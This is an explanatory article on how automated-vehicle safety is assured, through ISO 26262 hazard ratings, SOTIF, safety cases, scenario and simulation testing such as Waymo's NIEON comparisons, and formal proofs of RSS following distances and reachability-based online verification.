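Shorter or gentler false braking gets a separate goal with a lower level. Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017), in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, split a steering hazard in the same way. Their driverless vehicle shields roadworks on the hard shoulder of German motorways at up to 12 km/h, and the danger was that it might steer into traffic. They limited the steering angle and assigned that limit ASIL D. The vehicle could then drift into the next lane only slowly, which gave other drivers time to react, so the goal of staying on the shoulder fell to ASIL B.

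### When nobody is driving

In a car with driver assistance, the driver can cancel a false stop by pressing the accelerator, which might improve the controllability rating from C3 to C2 and lower the level to ASIL C. A driverless car lacks this safeguard, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* calls controllability "potentially problematic" for vehicles without a crew. Stolte and colleagues rate it as very low for level 4 and 5 vehicles with passengers. Without passengers, they write, it depends on the surrounding traffic.

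Losing the car's own driver matters more for some hazards than for others. The main defence against false braking is the driver behind, who is still there. But if the car fails to brake for a stationary queue, only its own driver could have helped.

In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW developed its first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They explain that a supervising driver also makes simple safeguards possible. In a lane-keeping assistant, a limit on steering force rules out violent swerves, and the driver corrects the mild errors that remain. A driverless car can't have a similar limit on its brakes, because it sometimes has to brake as hard as it can. It therefore has to tell a real obstacle from a false one.

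### How rare is rare enough

An ASIL doesn't specify how often the car may break a safety goal. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* also notes that the industry tends to check each hazard separately, and many small risks can add up to a large one. Werling and colleagues therefore give each hazard a share of the total risk the car may pose. For a system that is always at work, such as one following traffic, their formula can be rearranged to

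permitted failures per hour = permitted injuries per hour / (share of time in the situation × chance of a collision × chance of injury)

Suppose false braking is allowed to cause at most one death in a billion hours of driving. Suppose also that a vehicle is close behind 20% of the time, that one false stop in ten leads to a collision when a vehicle is close behind, and that one of these collisions in a hundred is fatal. The car may then brake falsely at most 10⁻⁹ / (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01) = 5 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, or once in 200,000 hours. At that rate, a fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would have one false stop every five days on average.

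Not every hazard needs a safety goal. In an example by Werling and colleagues, a tree falling just in front of the car is so rare that the maker can accept the risk. In another, the sensors are too weak for safe lane changes, so the maker removes lane changing from the product. Narrowing the ODD can make the target harder to meet, because human drivers may have fewer crashes in the easier conditions that remain.

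The goal of never braking falsely conflicts with the goal of always braking for real obstacles. In an example from Werling and colleagues, the vehicle ahead steers around a car that is partly blocking the lane. This happens once in 50 hours, and the automated car will crash if it doesn't react. If one crash in ten is fatal and the limit is one death in a billion hours, the system may fail to react only once in two million such encounters. Yet the hazard is rated only ASIL B (E2, C3, S3) because the situation is uncommon. A lower ASIL therefore doesn't mean that less reliable detection is acceptable.

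Their design uses a vote to meet both goals. Camera, radar and lidar each have their own tracking software, trained on separate data, and the car makes an emergency stop only if at least two of the three signal for one. Suppose the three miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. If their errors are independent, the vote fails about 1.1 times in 100,000. To show the same failure rate by testing only the complete car, the maker would need about 100,000 encounters without a miss.

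The vote reduces false braking in the same way. If each channel falsely requests a stop once in 100 hours, for one second, two requests overlap about once in six million hours, well below the permitted rate. But if one false request in a thousand has a cause that affects two channels at once, the car brakes falsely once in about 33,000 hours, six times the permitted rate. The safety case therefore most needs evidence that the sensors err independently. ISO 26262 allows a lower ASIL for each channel only if each can meet the safety requirement alone. None of these sensors can, so the vote does little to reduce what the standard requires of the design.

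### Misjudgement without a fault

ISO 26262 assumes that the intended behaviour is safe and addresses departures from it. Werling and colleagues point out that hitting a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction if nobody has specified that the car should slow down for potholes. The standard also calls for engineers to correct every error they find, but no camera system detects every pedestrian.

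ISO 21448 covers this gap. It addresses the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns harm caused by cars whose specification is incomplete or whose abilities fall short. ISO (2022) defines a triggering condition as something in a scenario that sets off such a weakness. In one of its examples, which is the hazard followed here, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The weakness is in the system's perception, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, perhaps its position just beyond the crest of a hill.

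The standard sorts scenarios into four areas. For false braking, they might contain the following:

| | Harmless | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car passes under ordinary bridges without braking | The car brakes for a sign gantry just beyond a crest |
| Unknown | An unusual load on a lorry that the car would handle correctly | A car advertised at full size on the back of a lorry, which nobody has tested |

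Analysis and testing shrink the unknown hazardous area by finding hazards. Engineers then make those hazards harmless by retraining the software, adding a sensor or keeping the car off certain roads, which shrinks the known hazardous area. The known area can grow for a while as hazards are found, so a longer list of known hazards may be a sign of progress.

Some hazards always remain unknown. Werling and colleagues know of no method that can be relied on to find every hazard, and Stolte and colleagues needed several rounds of expert meetings even for a vehicle that drives slowly along a hard shoulder. ISO 21448 therefore also applies once the vehicle is in service, when the maker must watch for new triggering conditions.

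According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), the standard mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for rating risk, so the difficulty with controllability remains. Werling and colleagues also object to running two processes side by side, because a false stop creates the same problem for the driver behind whether it comes from a software bug or a misread sign. They rate the behaviour once and look for its causes afterwards.

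### Machine learning and driverless systems

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to machine learning. Engineers can't fix the road-sign error by changing a line of code in a neural network, so they work on the data and tools that produce the network. To address false braking, they might specify how many gantries the training data must contain, in which light and from which distances, and set aside some of the recordings for testing.

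Werling and colleagues used this guidance but found that it doesn't solve their main problem, because it assumes that somebody has already translated the risk target for the whole car into an error rate for the network. The first edition also lists the same methods for every ASIL, whether the network can trigger an emergency stop or has a less critical function.

ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers level 3 and level 4 systems as a whole, including their design, verification and validation, and how cybersecurity affects their safety. It replaces a technical report that was developed from the industry white paper *Safety First for Automated Driving*. Like ISO/PAS 8800, it offers guidance and sets no pass/fail criteria for cars.

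### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case brings together the results of this work. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses a common definition: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. ISO 26262 also requires a safety case, but only to argue that the electronics are functionally safe. A driverless car's safety case must also cover misjudgement, misuse and daily operation.

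A fragment about false braking might look like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The car breaks the safety goal less than once in 200,000 hours | The design controls the known causes, and unknown causes are rare | The three claims below |
| One mistaken sensor channel cannot cause a false stop | Two of three channels must request it | Design review, and tests that feed false objects into one channel |
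| Known triggering conditions no longer cause false stops | Engineers corrected the system for each one | Replays of recorded gantries, signs and shadows |
| Unknown causes are rare | Long and varied driving would have revealed common ones | 600,000 motorway hours without an event |

This layout makes the weak points easier to find. The second claim fails if one scene can cause errors in two channels. The fourth needs 600,000 hours of trouble-free driving to give 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 200,000 hours. A hundred test cars driving ten hours a day would take 600 days, and after each software update it would be unclear how much of the earlier driving still counts.

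Hawkins and colleagues draw such arguments as diagrams, with black squares marking where a claim needs a further argument for confidence. The list of known triggering conditions should have a black square, because showing that the car handles every condition on the list proves little if the list is short.

### UL 4600, SACE, Waymo and the UN rules

Four frameworks use safety cases for driverless cars, with different purposes.

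| Framework | Purpose | Period covered | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Standard for judging a safety case | Whole life of the vehicle | How safe the vehicle must be |
| SACE | Method for building one | Before deployment | What counts as "sufficiently safe" |
| Waymo's approach | One company's basis for release | Development and service | The public can read the method but not the full case |
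| UN rules of 2026 | Condition for legal approval | Whole life of the system | Most numerical pass marks |

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, is mainly a very long checklist of topics that a safety case must address or give a reason for leaving out. This makes it hard for a manufacturer to forget one. The standard also requires an independent assessment.

SACE, from the University of York, gives more help with the argument. Its eight stages run from defining the system's operating conditions to verifying that the system meets its requirements. Version 1.1, issued in July 2026, mainly revised the verification stage and its argument pattern. The argument's top claim covers the system's entire operational life and splits into one claim about safety inside the operating conditions and another about safety outside them. However, SACE covers only work done before deployment,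 so a maker needs another method for the work after deployment. Hawkins and colleagues also leave machine-learning components to separate guidance.

The approach Waymo described in 2023 groups hazards by whether they come from the car's hardware and software, its driving behaviour or the running of the service. The third group is a useful addition, since the failure during the San Francisco power cut was mainly one of operations. The approach also includes a separate review of how credible the evidence is.

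The UN rules legally require a safety case. Connected Automated Driving describes it as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system meets the requirements and is free from unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the drafters chose this approach over a single measure of performance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group told a UN meeting in March that the rules rely more on the safety case, company processes and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests.

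That makes sense for software whose failures nobody can list in advance, but it leaves much to the judgement of whoever reads the case, so two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same car. A Chinese delegate said that China's national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs). A UN working group that meets in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 also has safety-case provisions on its agenda (GlobalAutoRegs).

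### The safety management system

A safety case describes the car at one moment, but the company keeps changing the car. The UN rules therefore also require a safety management system, meaning the company's processes for finding and controlling risk. UN News (2026) reports that these processes must cover the driving system's full life cycle and that auditors must check them.

Suppose a passenger reports that the car braked hard under a gantry. The process should ensure that somebody retrieves the recording, decides whether the braking was justified and searches the fleet's data for similar events. If the gantry is a new triggering condition, engineers correct the software, repeat the affected tests and revise the claim that unknown causes are rare. Somebody also needs the authority to keep the cars off that road in the meantime, even if this costs the company money.

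Auditors can check that these steps exist and that staff follow them. But a company can follow every step and still misjudge the recording, so an audit can't replace a review of the safety case.

### When the maker argues for its own car

The company that writes a safety case wants to sell the car or run the service. Its engineers also know which conclusion they are expected to reach, so they may look for evidence that supports it. For example, if they have to show that false braking is rare, they will get the best figures by testing on quiet motorways in good weather.

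In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft type with a long record was safe anyway. The manufacturer had left many of the hazards unresolved, yet an independent adviser still supported the work. The Nimrod case shows that independent assessors can counter a maker's bias only if they examine the evidence and are willing to object.

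Another answer is to write the objections into the case. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) builds on Assurance 2.0, a method that records counter-arguments, or "defeaters", beside the claims they challenge. In the false-braking fragment, one defeater would be that low sun on a wet gantry might mislead both the camera and the lidar. The maker must answer it with evidence or leave it visibly unresolved. Recording defeaters takes little work and gives an assessor a place to start, but a team can't record an objection it hasn't thought of. There is little evidence yet on whether this prevents crashes.

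UL 4600 adds safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold tied to a particular claim. The claim of one false stop in 200,000 hours is easy to test in a large fleet. If the true rate were ten times higher, 4,000 cars would have about 14 false stops in a week instead of one or two. A claim about deaths could take years to refute, so makers need indicators for more frequent events that lead up to serious crashes.

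An indicator also has to lead to action. The Austin school district's count of violations had already disproved any claim that Waymo's cars reliably stopped for school buses, but the cars kept driving near the buses. If a limit on violations had been set in advance, exceeding it could have automatically suspended the service during school journeys.

BMW's experience is the best evidence here that such a method can work. Werling and colleagues report that their framework supported the development, release and regulatory approval of a car that customers could buy. This shows that a manufacturer can complete the process for a low-speed system with a driver available to take over, but not that the safety argument predicted the car's crash rate. Some of the people reporting the success also work for BMW.

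### Arguing about learned driving

The false-braking fragment relies on parts that engineers can examine separately. An end-to-end model, a single neural network that turns camera images into steering and braking, may have no separate stage where engineers could find a gantry misclassified as a vehicle. If the model brakes under the gantry, engineers can see the error but may not be able to tell which part of the network to correct.

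Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, divide the safety argument by what the car does. They built a safety case for SimLingo, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into driving actions with explanations. Their hazard analysis covers five functions, such as reaching the destination, in nine situations, such as overtaking and reversing. They use two reusable patterns to argue that the model rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones. Instructions add a new cause of the hazard followed here, because a passenger might tell the car to stop in the fast lane.

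This gives an assessor claims to check, but each claim covers a vast range of scenes. If nobody knows why the model passed a thousand simulated overtakes, those passes are weak evidence that it will pass the next one. The SimLingo safety case also applies only to the CARLA simulator.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* instead borrows a checklist from factory quality control, which traces defects to people, machines, materials, methods, measurement and the environment. Engineers can use it to base the safety argument for an end-to-end model on how they built the network, including its training data, even when they can't explain its internal workings. Good data make a good network more likely but don't guarantee one.

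A more convincing argument may come from limiting what the network can do. In the BMW design, a "comfort channel" does the ordinary driving, and three simpler sensor channels intervene if it fails to keep a safe distance. A maker could put an end-to-end model in the comfort channel, cap its braking at 4 m/s² and require a vote for anything harder. The network could then never cause a violent false stop by itself, and the safety case could concentrate on the simpler parts. The drawback is that the network might detect a child about to run into the road before the other channels did, and the cap would prevent full braking until a second channel also called for it.

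## Testing by scenario, in simulation and on the road

Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from scenario tests, in which engineers put the car into a dangerous situation they chose in advance. Ordinary driving produces such situations too rarely to study. In a test, engineers can repeat a situation thousands of times, changing a speed or a gap slightly each time.

### From a sentence to a set of test cases

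Engineers usually refine a scenario in three stages, which the German research project PEGASUS named functional, logical and concrete. A cut-in goes through them like this:

| Stage | Cut-in |
|---|---|
| Functional | A slower car moves into the automated car's lane |
| Logical | Automated car at 20 m/s; other car at 10 to 15 m/s, moving sideways at 0.5 to 1.5 m/s; gap of 10 to 40 m |
| Concrete | Other car at 10 m/s, moving sideways at 1 m/s; gap of 25 m |

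Varying the other car's speed in steps of 1 m/s, its sideways speed in steps of 0.5 m/s and the gap in steps of 5 m gives 6 × 3 × 7 = 126 concrete cases. Adding five road surfaces, four kinds of light and ten types of vehicle raises the total to 25,200. Engineers call this "parameter explosion". They can't run every combination of every scenario, so they have to argue that the ones they chose are enough.

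### Where scenarios come from

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo built its scenario library for San Francisco and central Phoenix. Experts first combined types of road user, starting positions, traffic signals and manoeuvres, and removed combinations that cannot lead to a conflict, such as two oncoming cars that both turn right. They then checked the list against American crash databases. Because these databases contain little information about the seconds before a crash, the engineers added recordings from dashcams and instrumented cars, which also gave them realistic speeds.

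Waymo's driving data showed that crowds of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in suburban Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo already ran driverless taxis. Its engineers therefore added cases such as a pedestrian who breaks out of a crowd or jumps from the back of a lorry. The final library had over 13,000 scenarios, and 48% of them involved a pedestrian or cyclist.

A developer can check a scenario library's coverage by seeing how often real driving turns up something the library lacks, though nobody can state coverage as a percentage of everything that might happen on a road. Waymo reviewed 419 events in which a safety driver had taken over and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have collided. The library lacked 106 of them, or 25%, and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. Kusano and colleagues stress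 that most events were already in the library, but a quarter is a large share to miss after such a careful search. The engineers added the missing cases. It would be better evidence of good coverage if the library lacked a smaller share of the next batch of events.

The library also ignores how often each scenario occurs in traffic, so its pass rate cannot be converted into a crash rate.

### A careful driver as the pass mark

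Requiring zero collisions would be unfair, because some crashes are unavoidable. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark that inserts hazards into the path of driving models, places some of them only half a second ahead. Braking at up to 8 m/s² could not prevent a collision in 22% of those samples from one dataset and 28% from another.

The United Nations, in guidance annexed to Regulation 157, instead asks whether a competent and careful human would have avoided the crash. It offers two simulated drivers, neither of which steers, as the standard.

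One modelled driver reacts late, noticing a cut-in only when the other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. It takes 0.4 s to judge the risk, 0.75 s more to start braking, and another 0.6 s to reach 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²). It treats the situation as dangerous only when the time to collision is below 2 s. In the example, where the cars close at 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 11.5 m before this driver brakes and by 9.5 m during braking, so it needs 21 m. The regulation's binding cut-in formula is slightly stricter and gives about 19 m, measured from the same starting point.

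The table compares this driver with two imaginary automated systems that brake at 8 m/s² after different delays. Each speed in the table is the difference between the two cars' speeds at impact.

| Gap | Careful driver | System that responds in 0.5 s | System that responds in 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | Hits at 9.2 m/s | Avoids | Hits at 10 m/s |
| 20 m | Hits at 3.8 m/s | Avoids | Hits at 10 m/s |
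| 25 m | Avoids | Avoids | Hits at 4.5 m/s: fails |

The slow system fails only the 25 m case, because the careful driver could not have prevented the other two crashes. The fast system exceeds the pass mark. Under the UN guidance, automated systems are expected to prevent some crashes that its human model cannot.

The other simulated driver anticipates and has a reaction time of 0.75 s. It brakes at up to 4 m/s² when the distance is uncomfortable and at up to 6 m/s² when it is critical. If the same car cut in 50 m ahead, this driver would brake at about 2.5 m/s², while the late driver would do nothing until the gap had shrunk to 20 m.

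### Waymo's always-attentive driver

Drivers respond quickly to a sudden danger and more slowly to one that develops gradually. Waymo's reference model, NIEON (short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), allows for this. Analysts mark when another road user's behaviour first becomes surprising and when the danger is plain, and the model's response time rises in proportion to the interval between them. The model then brakes at up to 8.3 m/s². The simulator tries braking alone, braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right, and keeps the best result, which a human driver cannot do.

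Waymo sorts its scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. In each group, its software must have no more collisions than NIEON, both in total and among those likely to cause serious injury. The same rule applies to all conflicts with vehicles taken together, and to all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists taken together. Waymo gives NIEON a faster response in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. The software met these criteria for San Francisco and Phoenix.

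The groups prevent good results with cars from hiding bad results with cyclists. Within a group, though, the software can make up for five crashes that NIEON would have avoided by avoiding five that NIEON would have had. The collision count also leaves out impacts to the rear of the car, and the tests do not estimate secondary crashes, so software that passed by braking very hard could still endanger the driver behind.

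*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compares Waymo's software with NIEON in reconstructions of real crashes. The study began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. It excluded those with missing records, unsuitable vehicles, changed roads or speed limits above 45 mph, which left 72. Waymo's car took the place of one driver at a time, which gave 91 simulations.

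In 52 simulations, Waymo's car replaced the road user who had started the conflict, and none ended in a crash. In the other 39, it replaced the one who had to respond. It avoided 20 of those crashes without any urgent manoeuvre, and in three another vehicle hit it from behind. The remaining 16 required emergency braking or steering, and Scanlon and colleagues also ran NIEON in these cases.

| Result in 16 emergencies | Waymo | NIEON |
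|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two collisions in 16 is weak evidence. The injury risks are stronger evidence, because Waymo's car had the lower risk in all six cases where either it or NIEON crashed. In each of the six, a vehicle had turned left across the car's path, and in three, NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact. However, Waymo built the software, the simulator and the reference driver, and the software dates from 2022, when it first released the study.

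NIEON also takes over at the speed Waymo's car was already going. In one case this gave NIEON a higher injury risk than the original human driver, who had been going slightly slower. It could also hide a more serious fault, because if an automated car drives too fast past a row of parked vans, the test compares it with a driver who is also going too fast.

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a successor, the Reference Driver or ReD, which can also slow down before a conflict begins. It simulates a driver who keeps updating predictions of what others will do and acts to avoid surprises. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025) applied this approach to a braking lead vehicle, an oncoming car that drifts across the road and a driver who fails to yield. The model reproduced many findings about how people respond. ReD needs no human analysts, so Waymo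 could run it on thousands of scenarios. The research code is open for non-commercial use, so outsiders can check how demanding ReD is. To check Waymo's results, they would also need the company's driving software and scenarios.

### Searching for rare failures

A fixed library contains only situations that somebody has imagined or seen. In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm controls the car's surroundings and searches for a crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) demonstrated the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars. In a cut-in, the algorithm might choose the other car's acceleration and the errors in the automated car's sensors at every time step. It loses points for unlikely choices and many more points if the run ends without a crash, so it learns the most likely way to cause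 one.

The most likely crash isn't always informative. When Corso and colleagues applied the method to a pedestrian crossing, most of the crashes were not the car's fault, and many were nearly identical. They then rewarded the algorithm only for crashes in which the car had broken the RSS rules. In most of the new crashes, the car had behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor errors caused it not to stop for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it. A separate reward for crashes unlike earlier ones made the results more varied. Lee also describes a version that looks for situations in which one system fails and another does not, which could show what a software update has made worse.

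Such a search shows that a failure exists but not how often it would happen. Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, which *Nature* published in 2023, also estimated the crash rate. The traffic in their tests behaves like recorded human traffic nearly all the time. At critical moments, a neural network raises the chance that one nearby vehicle does something dangerous. To correct for this, each crash gets a weight:

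weight = probability of these manoeuvres in natural traffic / their probability in the test

If a driver would cut in dangerously once in 10,000 opportunities but the test makes it happen once in 10, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The table shows how many tests each method needs to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

| Test | Natural traffic | Learned opponents | Reduction |
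|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Real car on a motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The real car was a Lincoln running Autoware. It drove on a physical track while a computer added virtual traffic to what it sensed, so collisions with that traffic caused no damage.

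This is a large reduction in tests, but it leaves out the work of training the opponents. The estimate also can't be more accurate than the traffic model behind it. If the recordings contain no drivers who reverse on a motorway, the method gives that behaviour a probability of zero, however many tests it runs. Feng and colleagues mainly varied road layouts and the movements of other vehicles, and left weather for later work.

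### Four open-source autopilots

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, calculated the hard cases instead of searching for them. They focused on moments when a car must decide whether to wait or go, such as at a merge or junction. They used each car's braking and acceleration to calculate the distances at which going is only just safe, and tested around those distances. Every case had a safe choice, so any accident was avoidable.

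The tests revealed major defects in all four autopilots: Apollo, Autoware and the ones supplied with the Carla and LGSVL simulators. The table shows counts of the published verdicts for some of the tests.

| Autopilot | Manoeuvre | Cases | Accidents | Other rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | Merging from a standstill | 263 | 51 | 0 |
| Carla | Crossing at a yield sign from a standstill | 234 | 36 | 72 |
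| Carla | Crossing at traffic lights | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| LGSVL | Merging from a standstill | 447 | 173 | 0 |
| Autoware | Crossing at traffic lights | 60 | 0 | 10 |

The cases cluster around the hardest decisions, so these shares are not crash rates. The pattern of failures is more useful. When Carla's autopilot merged from a standstill, it waited safely if the approaching vehicle was 13.1 m away or less, and went safely if the vehicle was at least 28.1 m away. Between 14.4 m and 23.8 m, it crashed in every case. Distances picked at random up to 320 m would fall in that range only about 3% of the time. A single test at the calculated critical distance of 31.5 m would also have missed the crashes.

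Li and colleagues warn that comparing software with a model of a human driver can hide crashes that a person would have avoided. Their method avoids this problem because every test case has a safe solution. But their results are of little use for judging commercial fleets, because the autopilots tested are research systems and some have impossible abilities. LGSVL's autopilot brakes from 20 m/s to a stop at an average of 40 m/s², about five times what good brakes can do on a dry road.

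### How simulation, tracks and roads share the work

Waymo runs its whole scenario library in simulation, because it has only a few weeks to evaluate each candidate release. Many scenarios replay sensor data the company recorded on a closed track, sometimes after engineers have moved the other road users closer or made them faster. Scenarios that are too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as those with trams, use artificial sensor data.

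Road testing turns up situations that nobody has listed, but the safety driver usually takes over before the worst ones play out. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) therefore simulated what Waymo's cars would have done without the takeover. The results of road testing thus depend partly on the simulator. Of the cars' 47 contacts in 6.1 million miles in 2019, 18 were real and 29 simulated, according to Scanlon and colleagues.

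Waymo's simulator gives each software module a longer delay than the module needs 95% of the time on the road, so that the simulated car doesn't respond unrealistically fast. When engineers ran the full evaluation about ten times with the same software, the collision results for a group of scenarios nearly always varied by no more than 1.5% of the number of scenarios in the group. Before each launch of a driverless service, engineers repeat about 70 scenarios on a track with soft dummies. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track tests, and if the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one in most runs, meaning that it slowed no sooner.

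These criteria sensibly favour a pessimistic simulator. But the 70 scenarios are about 0.5% of the library, and because the dummies represent pedestrians and cyclists, the scenarios exclude conflicts with other vehicles, which make up 52% of the library. Comparing total collisions also lets errors cancel out, so a simulator that predicted two crashes that didn't happen and missed two that did would pass.

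### Simulators that learn from video

Some newer simulators are neural networks, known as world models, that generate the video a car's cameras would record if the car followed a given path. With a world model, engineers don't have to build each scene by hand. However, recorded driving contains very few crashes, so a network trained on it may not have learned what a crash looks like.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests whether such models reproduce collisions. The models continue 100 source videos. Annotators judge whether each clip shows a collision, without knowing which model made it. If there is no collision, they may record why. Sometimes the other road user brakes or turns away, which could happen in reality. In other clips that road user vanishes, the automated car leaves the path it was given, or the scene freezes.

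If a pedestrian in a learned simulator vanishes just before impact, a test that should have failed is counted as a pass. Such a simulator is therefore safer to use for finding failures than for counting passes, because an engineer can watch each crash and reject the unrealistic ones, while nobody checks the passes one by one.

### Mobileye's objections

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued in 2017 that a simulator validated for one driving policy may be wrong for the next. If an update to the policy makes the car hesitate halfway through a turn, human drivers behind it may respond in ways that the simulator's validation did not cover.

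In one case at Waymo, a new release braked earlier and harder for a crossing pedestrian than the old one, which had braked lightly and passed close by. Kusano and colleagues considered the new behaviour more cautious, but the number of simulated collisions rose. A real pedestrian might have stopped when the car braked, but the simulation used a scripted pedestrian who kept walking regardless of what the car did.

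Waymo responds by repeating the track comparison with the software it is about to release. This works fairly well for emergencies that last a few seconds, when other people have little time to react to the car, but less well for long interactions such as merging into a queue. Feng and colleagues found that their learned opponents gave accurate results for a second driving model without retraining, but they checked those results against another simulation, which doesn't answer the objection.

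Mobileye's researchers also warned that developers can tune a system to pass scenarios they know. Waymo runs this risk because its engineers can use the library to test individual changes during development. Kusano and colleagues defend a fixed set because it lets them compare one release with the next, and they rely on other simulations and road testing to find new failures.

Unannounced test cases would expose such tuning, and would also suit NHTSA's planned standards. If software avoided a collision in 99% of the cut-ins its developers had tuned it on but in only 90% of equally difficult unannounced ones, the lower figure would belong in the safety case.

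## Mathematical proofs and checks made while driving

A mathematical proof can cover every speed and gap at once, while tests cover only the cases somebody runs. But the proof applies only to a simplified car on a simplified road. It shows that the car does not cause a collision if every other road user stays within stated limits and the car always responds as required.

Hasuo describes this as assume-guarantee reasoning, which requires two arguments. The first shows that the car avoids a collision if it starts from a safe state and makes the required response, provided that others keep to their duties. The second shows that the car keeps to its own duties while responding, because other vehicles rely on them. For RSS, the second argument is still informal because the duties include phrases such as "don't cut in recklessly".

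### Two cars in one lane

The proof for following another car compares two stopping points. One is where the rear car would halt if it braked at b_min from now on, and the other is where the front car would halt if it braked at b_max. The rear car's stopping point must never lie beyond the front car's:

x_r + v_r² / (2·b_min) ≤ x_f + v_f² / (2·b_max)

Here x_r is the position of the rear car's front bumper, and x_f is the position of the front car's rear bumper. The proof is by induction. The inequality holds at the start, and every permitted step preserves it.

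If the gap is at least the RSS distance, both cars may drive freely for one response time. In the first worked example for following, both cars travel at 30 m/s, 58.4 m apart. In the worst case, over the half-second response time, the rear car accelerates to 31.5 m/s and covers 15.4 m, while the front car brakes to 26 m/s and covers 14 m. The gap shrinks to 57.0 m. The rear car now needs 99.2 m to stop and the front car 42.2 m, a difference of 57.0 m, so the remaining gap is just enough to avoid a collision.

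If the gap is smaller than the RSS distance, the rear car must brake at b_min or harder. Its stopping point then cannot move forward, and the front car's cannot move back. The rear car can still stop in time after either kind of step.

### The machine-checked proof

*Slow Down, Move Over* repeats this argument in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. The software checked that two cars in one lane never collide under RSS, whether they drive in the same direction or towards each other. It also checked that the distances RSS requires are minimal, meaning that if the cars start even slightly closer, some permitted sequence of actions ends in a crash.

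The researchers report no correction to the RSS formulas, but they had to state several conditions explicitly:

- The cars start at a safe distance.
- b_min is smaller than b_max, which excludes a rear car with the better brakes.
- Neither car reverses direction without stopping first.
- A stopped car may stay stopped instead of having to brake further.

The head-on proof also uses one minimum braking rate for both cars, although under RSS the car on the wrong side should brake harder. The model leaves out tyre friction and sideways motion. Sideways motion is harder to handle because a car can drift left and then right without stopping in between. The machine-checked result therefore supports the rules for following and for oncoming traffic, but not those for changing lanes.

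To apply the proof to tests, the researchers wrote a controller that makes one choice wherever the model permits many. They proved that the model permits every choice this controller makes, then translated the controller into Python using rules they had also proved correct, treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact. They also derived a monitor from the same model, which raises an alarm when no permitted action could have led from one state to the next.

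In one simulation, a faulty controller accelerated for one time step too long. The monitor raised the alarm at that step, when braking would still have prevented the crash. A crash without an earlier alarm would have revealed a mistake in the model instead.

### Everywhere other road users could be

Reachability analysis calculates every position that other road users could occupy at each moment over the next few seconds. The car's path must stay clear of all these positions. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) demonstrated the method in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

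Suppose a car ahead is moving at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s². After 1 s it will be between 16 and 21.5 m further on, and after 2 s between 24 and 46 m, so the range of possible positions grows from 5.5 m to 22 m. If every vehicle could also steer anywhere, the areas they could reach would soon fill the road, so researchers usually exclude illegal behaviour such as speeding. Exact areas are hard to calculate. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich told Tech Briefs that they use simplified motion models that include everything a real road user could do, so any error makes the area too large.

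In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) built a safety layer on this method. It aims for "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident, whatever others do within the traffic rules. For each new plan, the layer searches for a fallback path that branches off the plan, avoids all the predicted areas and ends in a state that stays safe, such as standing still in a suitable place. If it finds one, the car may follow the plan as far as the branch. Otherwise the car takes the fallback from the previous plan, so a safe response always remains, as in the two-car proof.

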